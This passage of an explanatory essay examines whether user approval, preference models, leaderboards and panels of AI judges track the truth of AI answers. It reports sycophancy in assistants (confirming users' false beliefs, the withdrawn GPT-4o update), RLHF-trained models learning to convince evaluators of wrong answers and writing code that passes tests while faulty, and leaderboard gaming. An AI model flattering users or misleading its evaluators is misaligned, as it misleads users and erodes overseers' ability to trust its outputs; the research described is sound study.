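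Sparrow et al. (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief or action only where people accept responsibility for them. This suits the airport, which has staff to answer for a wrong announcement. For a chatbot it seems too strict as a rule about belief, because a long record of accurate answers is evidence whether or not anyone accepts the blame for the next one. Responsibility may still matter indirectly, since a company that has to answer for errors has more reason to prevent them. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) take seriously the claim that chatbots can make assertions, but they also find the objections weighty and leave the question open.

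The dispute may be avoidable. The Virginia Tech thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026) proposes treating an AI as a human testifier only within a model, much as scientists reason by analogy. Philosophers could then apply their work on choosing between experts to AI without claiming that it has intentions or beliefs. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, similarly argue that "scientific instrument" and "expert" need not be exclusive categories. The approach seems sensible as long as people notice where the comparison fails. For example, the system behind an AI product can be replaced while the name stays the same, which a patient who has learned to trust her doctor doesn't have to worry about.

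### Making a record worth more

The proposals by Marchal and colleagues, who are researchers at Google, address some of the reasons a record of correct answers may not carry over to the next one. They argue that trust in an AI should depend on whether it reliably behaves as an honest and careful source would, and that it doesn't need beliefs or any other particular internal state. This conflicts with Pritchard's condition for trusting a person, and it doesn't resolve his worry about safety, because behaviour that is reliable in tests may still be fragile.

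Marchal and colleagues want developers to show competence by meeting agreed standards in each domain before they release a system widely. Experts would supervise the tests, which would include deliberate attempts to make the system fail. Such tests would reduce the problem of easy questions, and separate standards for law and medicine would keep success in one from being mistaken for success in the other. Marchal and colleagues also think that fixed sets of questions are too narrow for systems that search for new information. They want tests of whether an AI keeps its knowledge up to date and revises related beliefs. For example, an AI that learns of a new pope should also reconsider what it says about the Church's positions.

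To address the problem of replaced models, they suggest digital credentials that could identify which version of a model an AI agent is running on, and public logs of significant updates. A user who saw that the version had changed would know to start counting correct answers again. She would not learn from either measure whether the new version was better or worse on her questions.

They also want an AI to be able to explain which tools and evidence led to its answer, how it weighed conflicting evidence, and what would show the answer to be wrong. This would give users and outside experts more to check than the answer itself. But they acknowledge that the reasoning current models display may be a plausible story made up afterward, and that a detailed explanation can make people rely on a system too much.

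## What a user's approval measures, and what happens when it becomes the target

The woman with the 52 answers gave a thumbs-up to wrong advice about a missed dose and a thumbs-down to a correct answer about her father's landlord. Two ratings don't show much about her judgment, let alone anyone else's. But developers collect such ratings in huge numbers, train assistants on them and rank models by them, usually without knowing which answers were right. Approval is evidence that an answer is true only if users approve true answers more often than false ones.

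### The likelihood ratio of approval

The *likelihood ratio of approval* is how often users approve true answers divided by how often they approve false ones. By Bayes' rule, it converts the odds that an answer is true before anyone rates it into the odds afterwards:

odds after approval = odds before approval × likelihood ratio of approval

Suppose an assistant is right 70% of the time, and users approve 80% of its true answers and 60% of its false ones. Out of 100 answers, users approve 56 of the 70 true ones and 18 of the 30 false ones. Of the 74 approved answers, 56 are true, so approval raises the probability that an answer is true from 70% to about 76%.

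Now suppose users approve 70% of true answers and 85% of false ones, perhaps because the false ones are more reassuring. The ratio of these rates is 0.82, and an approved answer has only a 66% chance of being right. Anyone who knew these rates should trust an answer a little less after learning that a user approved it.

A thumbs-down can be more informative than a thumbs-up. With the first pair of rates, users reject 20% of true answers and 40% of false ones, so a thumbs-down halves the odds that an answer is true and lowers the probability from 70% to 54%. This 16-point fall is larger than the 6-point rise after a thumbs-up. With the second pair, a thumbs-down doubles the odds and raises the probability to 82%.

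A high approval rate doesn't by itself make approval strong evidence that an answer is true. If users approve 95 answers out of 100 and only 70 are true, they must be approving at least 25 of the 30 false ones, so their approval rate for true answers is at most 1.2 times their rate for false ones. Making every answer more pleasant can also weaken approval as evidence. Suppose a friendlier tone halves the rejection rates in the first example, so that users approve 90% of true answers and 80% of false ones. The ratio drops from 1.33 to 1.13, even though users are happier.

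Calculating the ratio requires knowing which answers are correct, and ratings from ordinary use seldom include that information. Jones and colleagues had an answer key for their experiments, so their results give a rough estimate if we count being persuaded as approval. The ratio was about 1.5 in the first conversations of two experiments, on questions participants had felt sure about. By the last conversation of Experiment 1, when participants were mostly guessing, it was about 0.9, close enough to 1 that the difference could be due to chance.

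### Half a million rated conversations

The largest study of approval in ordinary use, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), sampled more than 500,000 interactions with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. An AI classifier flagged conversations in which the assistant risked distorting users' beliefs, making their value judgments for them, or taking over decisions that depended on their values. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand showed a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs. In these cases, the assistant seldom made things up and far more often enthusiastically confirmed what the user already suspected, such as a theory that someone was persecuting them.

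For all three kinds of risk, users gave the flagged conversations a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Approval was also above average when the conversation showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief. It was well below average when users had acted on the assistant's advice, or adopted its value judgments, in ways that conflicted with their own values. Many of these users expressed regret. Some had sent a message the assistant drafted, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me".

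One explanation is that people approve less once they find out how the advice turned out. Someone who sent the message and lost a friend has had that feedback, unlike someone who has just been told that her neighbours are spying on her. But the ratings are low partly because the classifier identified these cases largely by users' expressions of regret, and people who are complaining rarely click thumbs-up.

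The above-average ratings are harder to explain away. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, so it isn't just the result of complaints about broken code lowering the overall average. But these ratings don't give a likelihood ratio either. Users rated whole conversations, so a thumbs-up may have been for something else the assistant said, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker reply. A conversation that risks distorting someone's beliefs may also contain no false statements. Sharma and colleagues cautiously conclude that users sometimes prefer such interactions in the short term.

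### How comparisons become a training target

To train on approval, developers need a score for every answer the assistant might give, including answers nobody has rated. They usually start by showing people two answers to the same question and asking which is better. They then train a *preference model*, which learns from these comparisons to predict which answer people will prefer. Most use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

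P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here *r_A* and *r_B* are the scores of the two answers. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, and is 50% when they are equal. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The developer then has the assistant write many answers, scores them with the preference model, and adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

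An answer's truth affects this process only through the raters' choices. If they prefer a confident error to the correct answer 60% of the time, a preference model that fits their choices scores the error higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41. The model is still correct, since its purpose is to predict what people prefer.

Training can turn a modest preference among raters into a much stronger tendency in the assistant. Developers commonly penalise the assistant for drifting too far from its original behaviour. In the standard version of this method, the optimal result multiplies the odds of giving one answer rather than another by exp(score difference / β), where β is the weight of the penalty. With β at 0.1, a difference of 0.41 in favour of an error multiplies its odds by about 58. An assistant that initially gave the correct answer 90% of the time would end up giving the error about 86% of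 the time, even though 40% of raters preferred the correct answer. Real training usually stops well short of this optimum and includes other rewards, so the example overstates what would happen to a commercial assistant.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether a real preference model would push an assistant toward harmful answers. They wrote prompts that might draw such answers, including one kind where a user asks the assistant to confirm a dubious claim, and kept the 360 most likely to do so. For each prompt, they sampled 32 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had the preference model choose the best one from larger and larger groups. If the preference model favoured harmful answers, they should have become more common among its choices as the groups grew.

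The frequency of these answers didn't change much. Anthropic had trained the preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, so its training had apparently avoided the bias in the thumbs-up ratings. But the model hadn't learned to steer away from these answers either. The prompts were artificial and deliberately difficult, so the result may not hold for ordinary questions.

### Do raters prefer agreement?

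*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. The usual explanation is that raters like answers that agree with them, and training on their ratings amplifies the tendency to agree. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Mrinank Sharma and others, 2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants and gave evidence that human preference data rewarded it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models on human-style approval and had people judge the answers with little time to check them. The training made the models better at convincing these people that wrong answers were right, without making the answers more accurate.

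Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta have since found that the preference for agreement is weaker than this history suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) points out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. The researchers had an AI grader assess both how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim was valid, in three collections of human comparisons. Paid crowdworkers made the comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, members of the public rated answers to their own questions in Chatbot Arena, and annotators in five countries made the comparisons in Community Alignment.

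| Dataset | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of comparisons in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the effect weak. It is small in any one comparison, but 59% is almost the same as the 60% in the example above, and training could amplify the effect in the same way.

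Whether that would be harmful depends on when raters prefer agreement. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, such as defending bad treatment of a friend, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while Community Alignment's annotators favoured the less agreeable one by 2 points. Perhaps people are worse at judging answers to their own questions because they are the ones being criticised. This is only a guess, since the datasets also differ in their questions, instructions and raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even justified preferences could have a bad effect, because a model trained on many examples of users who were right may learn to agree with users in general.

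They also found causes of sycophancy that don't involve human approval. When they had an AI write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, some of the criteria explicitly rewarded agreement, including one that favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained on criteria that emphasised such values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% when the criteria emphasised the opposite. They had picked the values because they expected them to encourage sycophancy, so this shows only that it can happen. Giving a model a short profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average across 14 models.

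### How people rate a sycophantic answer

Preference datasets mix many kinds of question, but an experiment can hold the question fixed and change only whether the assistant sides with the user. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three such experiments with 2,405 Americans. They first took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, choosing ones where the community had ruled against the writer. On average, eleven AI models sided with the writer in 51% of these posts.

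In two of the experiments, participants imagined that they had written such a post, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight turns. Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live conversations, they also trusted the sycophantic assistant more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

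If the Reddit verdicts were right, participants in the first two experiments preferred the wrong answer, so the likelihood ratio of approval was below 1. But Cheng and colleagues selected these disputes because GPT-4o had disagreed with the community about them, so they may be closer calls than most. The live conversations had no outside verdict, and some of those 800 people were presumably in the right.

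The comparison also exaggerates how much people like flattery, because few people would enjoy the alternative. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in the study's preprint that, for the eight-turn live conversations, they told one version of the assistant to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiments had no version that avoided both judgments, because people tended to read neutral replies as taking their side. The gap in quality ratings is surprisingly small given how harsh the second version was.

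Telling participants that a person had written the reply raised its ratings but didn't change how much the flattery influenced them. Participants described the sycophantic assistant as "objective" and "fair" about as often as the critical one. They seem to have approved of it because they thought it was right, without realizing that it was flattering them.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

When OpenAI gave users' approval more weight in training GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, the resulting update flattered users. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025, and users quickly noticed the flattery. The updated model also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

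OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had good reason to think this would help, because in its experience a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It may well be right, since rejection can be informative even when approval isn't. But the new reward, along with other changes, seems to have weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

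OpenAI also relied on approval to decide whether the update was safe to release. It gave the new model to a small group of users and compared their ratings and usage with everyone else's, and the results were good. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' response. This trial could hardly have caught the problem, because a trial that measures what users like will favour a sycophantic model if they like it.

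It isn't certain that the ratings caused the failure. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let testers' doubts block a launch even when the ratings are good.

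### Training for warmth

A developer can also skip ratings and train a model for a quality that people are expected to like. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had the assistant's replies in real conversations rewritten to sound warmer while keeping their content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies. The training set contained 3,667 pairs of messages, according to the July 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*.

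The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average than that of the originals on questions about medicine, trivia, conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which doesn't describe the average result. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief along with the question, and to 11.9 points when the user said they were sad.

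Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out the most obvious alternative explanation by training three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also kept their scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem. The problem probably arises because, in the human writing models learn from, people who are being kind often avoid contradicting each other.

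This experiment shows that training a model to be warmer, which developers might do to please users, can make it less accurate. No user's approval went into the training, so the experiment doesn't show that approval itself has this effect. Whether users prefer warmth is less clear. Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the replies separately from whose side the replies took, and a warmer tone made no detectable difference to the quality ratings.

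### From votes to rankings

Public leaderboards use approval to compare models. The best known is Arena, which started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Arena fits the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes, giving a score to each model instead of each answer. Under this formula, a model gains more from beating a strong rival than a weak one.

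Arena reports scores on a scale like chess ratings, where a 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 70 points. Arena says it has collected more than 82 million votes. With that many votes, chance has little effect on the overall ranking, but the number of votes can't correct for a preference that most voters share.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these comparisons across 243 models. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena and so had a stake in the findings. They mainly objected that a few large companies could privately test many unnamed versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

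Picking the best of several scores overstates a model's quality even if all the versions are identical. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice, and the two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Arena replied, correctly, that the difference was within the margin of error, but picking the higher score is misleading because such differences can arise by chance. The margins were about 20 points either way, which implies a typical error of about 10. With that error, the best of 10 identical copies would score about 15 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high.

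Singh and colleagues suggested a much larger effect, but their figures are hard to reconcile. They give a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Both figures come from simulations, and Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread between versions arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and said even this disappears as new votes come in.

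New votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from finding or building a version that suits the voters. Arena regards the second part as a benefit, since a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. That is fair if the version voters like best is also the most accurate, but votes alone can't establish that.

The version of Llama 4 Maverick that did well on the LMArena leaderboard wasn't the one Meta released to the public. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*, the ordinary version did significantly worse. This is a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

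Companies can also learn what voters like from the data Arena gives them. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of this data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little improvement on other tasks. Arena pointed out that an AI judges that test, so the experiment doesn't show that human voters would have preferred the model trained on Arena data.

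The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports on a later study by researchers at MIT and IBM, who found that removing two of 57,477 votes changed which model came first. The two models were versions of GPT-4 with nearly identical scores, so a very small change in the votes could reverse their order. This is a good reason to ignore small differences at the top, but not to doubt that a model 200 points ahead is more popular.

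### What Arena has changed

Arena has adopted some of the critics' proposals. Under the rules in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, a model tested before release has only a preliminary score until enough new votes arrive. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that quietly stopped appearing in comparisons, while Arena officially listed only 47. A company that wants a score for a model shortly before its release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model, which would rule out a repeat of the Llama 4 episode.

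Arena has not adopted the proposal that Singh and colleagues considered most urgent, which was to publish the score of every version a company tests. Companies may still test several versions in private, with no stated limit on the number, and Arena sends them the results. They can therefore choose the version that voters like best, as long as they release it.

Scores on the text leaderboard were close in late November 2026. IT之家's weekly ranking, *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points and Claude Opus 4.7 tenth with 1,501. A 26-point lead means voters would prefer the first model to the tenth only about 54% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth, one point behind the much older Claude Opus 4.6. Voters who type a question and read two answers apparently find it hard to tell these models apart, or don't care about the ways they differ.

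### Where approval does track quality

On Arena's web development leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 came first in the same week and Claude Opus 4.6 wasn't in the top ten. The gap between first and tenth was 77 points, so voters would prefer the first model to the tenth about 61% of the time. One explanation is that people judge a web page better than an essay, because they can see whether the menu opens. But models may also differ more in programming than in conversation, and scores from the two leaderboards aren't directly comparable, so these rankings are only suggestive.

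Approval is probably better evidence when users have tested an answer before rating it. A user who runs a program first learns at least whether it works in the cases she tried. Suppose 70% of programs work, and users approve 90% of the working ones and 15% of the broken ones. The likelihood ratio is then 6, and approval raises the chance that a program works from 70% to 93%. The same reasoning applies to a recipe someone has cooked or directions she has followed. It also favours asking for a rating a week after the answer instead of a minute after, whenever a week is long enough to find out whether the answer was right.

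Approval is also a good measure when pleasing the user is the whole purpose. If she asks for a funnier birthday message or a gentler version of an email, her opinion largely determines whether the answer is good. If the email describes a lease, her opinion doesn't determine whether that description is correct, even though she gives one rating for both tone and accuracy.

Running the code exposes only the faults that the user's tests trigger. Some of the models that Wen and colleagues trained wrote programs that were partly wrong but passed every test their evaluators had thought of. A shop owner who asks for a booking page and tries one booking will approve a page that fails when two customers book at once.

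## When many approvals amount to evidence

One thumbs-up is usually weak evidence that an answer is true, but the hundreds that a popular answer collects can together be strong evidence. They are weaker evidence if the people or models who approve tend to make the same mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out when a majority is more reliable than a single voter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), by Dietrich and Spiekermann, gives his theorem in modern terms. A group votes between two options, one of which is correct. Every voter has the same chance of being right, above 50% (*competence*), and whether one voter is right doesn't affect the chance that another is (*independence*). If both conditions hold, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows.

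The chance that exactly *i* of *n* voters are right is:

C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i)

Here *p* is each voter's chance of being right, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick *i* voters out of *n*. With nine voters, the chance that the majority is right is the sum of the results for five through nine right votes.

| Each voter is right | Majority of 9 is right | Majority of 99 is right |
|---|---|---|
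| 70% of the time | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 60% of the time | 73% | 98% |
| 40% of the time | 27% | 2% |

Nine mediocre voters can make a good jury, but if each voter is wrong more often than right, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

People who rate AI answers can fail the competence condition without being bad judges overall. In the earlier example, users approve 80% of true answers and 60% of false ones, and the assistant is right 70% of the time. If we read approval as a vote for "true", each rater judges 68% of all answers correctly, but only 40% of the false ones. A majority of nine such raters, voting independently, approves 98% of the true answers and 73% of the false ones, so it is right about 77% of the time. With a million raters, the majority would approve everything and be right only 70% of the time.

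The size of the majority still carries information. Among a million of these raters, about 80% approve a true answer and 60% approve a false one, so anyone who knew those rates could tell the two apart. If seven out of ten raters approve, which is halfway between the typical results for a true answer and a false one, the probability that the answer is true falls from 70% to about 69%. Some methods for correcting majorities build on this idea.

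### The effective number of votes

With these rates, each approval multiplies the odds that the answer is true by 1.33, the likelihood ratio of approval. If all ten raters approve, and they judged independently, their approvals together multiply the odds by 1.33 to the power of 10, or about 18. An answer that had a 70% chance of being true would then have a chance of about 98%.

The raters may not be independent. Perhaps they all read the same misleading article, or they all like a confident tone. If their ten approvals carry only as much information as two independent ones, the probability rises to about 81%.

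The *effective number of votes* is the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as a set of correlated ones. For *k* votes whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, it is:

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging *k* independent votes divides the variance of a single vote by *k*. If each pair of votes has a correlation of *r*, averaging instead multiplies that variance by (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k. The effective number is the number of independent votes that would give the same variance, so it is only a rough guide to how reliable a majority is or how far the majority should change someone's beliefs.

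Ten votes with a correlation (r) of 0.44 count as about two independent votes. Adding more voters would hardly help, because the effective number of votes can never exceed 1 / r, which is about 2.3. r has to be the correlation between the voters' errors, not their votes, because two voters who are always right also always agree.

### Panels of models that make the same mistakes

Developers often have several AI models vote on an answer, because models are cheaper and faster than people. They hope that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the most common label among 100 human annotators as the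 correct answer.

The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine votes were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. The majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model on 71.8%. The majority was right about 94% of the time in a simulation where the models kept their individual error patterns but made errors independently.

All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent models would all have failed on fewer than one. They were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 29 of those, or 9%. (On the other 22 of the 51, they were split between the two wrong labels.)

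Choosing one model from each family didn't help, and the three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456, perhaps because their reasoning led them to the same mistakes.

The answer key is a weakness of this study because Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagreed. If all nine models read an ambiguous sentence in one defensible way and most annotators read it in another, the models' agreement counts as a shared error. But ambiguity can't explain most of the result. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine votes were still worth only 2.67. On a separate test with a fixed answer key, where the models had to pick the better of two answers, the nine votes were worth 1.99.

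Kohli builds on *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 350 models that was presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. The paper measures how often two models pick the same wrong option when both answer a question wrongly. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

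Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, they may therefore become less useful as checks on one another. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge overrates weaker models, because it marks their wrong answers correct when it would have made the same mistake.

Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Even students who had never met would pick the same wrong answers more often than chance. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain some of the link with accuracy, since good models would agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. But neither explanation makes a panel more useful, because a shared mistake misleads a person counting votes whether it comes from similar training or a tempting option.

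Suppose someone asks two assistants that are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If the assistants made errors independently and chose wrong options at random, an answer they agreed on would be right 98% of the time. With Kohli's error correlation of 0.39 and the 60% agreement that Kim and colleagues found when both are wrong, it would be right about 92% of the time. A second opinion is still worth having, but an agreed answer would be wrong about 8% of the time rather than 2%.

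More recent models show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had checked. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues don't explain how they calculated this average. If they included questions that only one model got wrong, the figure is too high, because each of those questions would count as full agreement.

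A majority vote of the 15 models scored 0.843, which beat 11 of them and their average of about 0.75, but fell short of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 0.905. Someone who didn't know which model was best would therefore have done better, on average, with the vote than with a model picked at random, so Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that majority voting "does not help".

They also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the group "knows" the answer but voting can't recover it. This figure means very little, because if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of the questions.

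### When a panel helps

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Ning Liu (2026) reports much better results for panels. Four models from different companies each solved a problem once, and their most common answer counted as the panel's. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the panel was right 70.0% of the time, compared with 43.3% for the most common answer when one model tried each problem 32 times. Some of that gap could arise because the other models were better at mathematics. But when Liu matched the accuracy of the panel's members to that of the repeated model, a panel of different models still scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher.

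Liu's and Kohli's findings on how similar models are are consistent. Liu found an error correlation of 0.47 between models from different families, which is higher than Kohli's average, and 0.68 between repeated answers from one model. By the formula, four votes at 0.47 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent votes, while 32 votes at 0.68 are equivalent to about 1.4. A panel of different models can therefore be much less informative than it looks and still be more informative than asking one model repeatedly.

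The kind of question also matters. When several models get a competition problem wrong, they usually give different wrong numbers, so two right answers out of four can win the vote. On a yes-or-no question, all the wrong votes go to the same answer.

Liu describes this with a formula for how often a whole panel agrees on a wrong answer:

chance of a unanimous error = chance that all *M* models are wrong × s^M

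Here *s* is the chance that a model gives the most tempting wrong answer when it is wrong. Under Liu's assumptions about how difficulty varies, four models that are each right 70% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.47, would all be wrong on about 11% of questions, compared with 0.8% if their errors were independent. The four correlated models would all give the same wrong answer on about 7% of questions if *s* is 90%, but on only about 0.1% if *s* is 30%.

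Unanimous agreement among models deserves much more trust in mathematics than in science. When Liu's four models all agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on a set of 500 mathematics problems, but only 76.9% of the time on graduate-level science questions. Many of their shared science errors came from applying the same convention, such as reporting a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question called for another.

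Forecasting gives more mixed evidence. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models to estimate the probability that each of 254 statements from a prediction market would turn out true. Some models' training data might have included the outcomes, so he used only the 94 statements settled after every model's training ended to test ways of combining the forecasts. He scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), so lower scores are better.

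The simple average of the models' forecasts scored 0.313 and was on the right side of 50% only 51% of the time. A formula that weighted each model, with weights fitted to 160 earlier questions, scored 0.241, which was better than any single model. It gave more weight to models whose errors differed from the others', largely regardless of their accuracy, and gave nine of the 15 models a negative weight.

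Douven takes this as evidence that a crowd of models can be wise if someone combines their forecasts well. But answering 50% to every question would score 0.25, which is better than the simple average and only slightly worse than the learned formula. Much of the improvement may have come from making overconfident forecasts less extreme. The formula also separated true statements from false ones better, giving a randomly chosen true statement a higher probability than a false one 63% of the time, while the simple average did no better than chance.

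### Large groups of similar voters

Errors do the most damage when the largest group of similar voters is also inaccurate. In *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, Berti-Equille (2026) tested 13 AI agents built on five underlying models. On 160 general-knowledge questions, the four agents built on Qwen 2.5 were right 76% to 83% of the time. The six built on Llama 3.2 had more votes but were right only 43% to 49% of the time. A majority vote of all the agents was right 62.4% of the time. Accuracy rose to 71.6% when Berti-Equille gave the agents built on each model roughly one vote between them.

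This correction can also make results worse. Berti-Equille tried thousands of smaller panels made from the same agents. On the general-knowledge questions, discounting similar agents helped in 98% of randomly chosen panels whose largest group was not the most accurate. It hurt in 84% of those whose largest group was the most accurate, because it took votes away from the agents that were usually right. Neither of the two tests she tried could distinguish these cases without an answer key.

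Berti-Equille used 20 questions with known answers to choose the best agent. This gave better results than any voting method on three of her four sets of questions. On the fourth, nearly every agent was right anyway.

The table compares the majority vote with the average and best models in three of these studies.

| Study | Average model | Majority vote | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 67.5% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
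| Manrique and colleagues, Colombian law | 74.6% | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Berti-Equille, general knowledge | 59.5% | 62.4% | 82.3% |

The vote beat the average model every time, but it never clearly beat the best one. A vote is therefore most useful to someone who can't tell which model is best, and much less useful once they have a few correct answers to check the models against.

### When voters can see earlier votes

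Models can share errors without seeing each other's answers. People can too, but public voting makes their judgments even less independent, because voters can see how others have voted. In 1992 the economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described an *information cascade*, in which people sensibly ignore their own information and copy those who went before them.

Suppose readers vote one at a time on an answer that is equally likely to be true or false. Each reader has a private hunch that is right 70% of the time and sees all the earlier votes. The first reader has only her hunch, so she votes with it. If the second reader's hunch matches her vote, he votes the same way. If it doesn't, his hunch and her vote cancel out as evidence, and we can assume he goes with his hunch.

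Suppose the first two readers approve. The third reader can infer that both had favourable hunches. Even if her own hunch is unfavourable, she has two pieces of evidence for the answer and one against, so the answer has a 70% chance of being true. She approves whatever her hunch is. The fourth reader knows this and learns nothing from her vote, so he is in the same position she was. He approves too, and so does everyone after him.

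The first two readers' hunches are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. Otherwise their votes cancel out and the process starts again with the next two readers. The crowd therefore settles on the wrong verdict in 9 out of every 58 cases, or about 16% of the time. A thousand public approvals in a cascade provide only as much evidence as two independent ones. If the same readers had voted in secret, the majority would have been wrong 10% of the time with nine readers and almost never with 99.

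Because a cascade rests on so little evidence, a single well-informed person can break it. After two favourable hunches, the odds that the answer is true are about 5.4 to 1. If a reader's own test makes her 90% sure that the answer is false, her odds of 9 to 1 against it outweigh those in its favour, so she should vote against it however many people have approved. Later readers who know that she tested the answer should give her vote more weight than the thousand before it.

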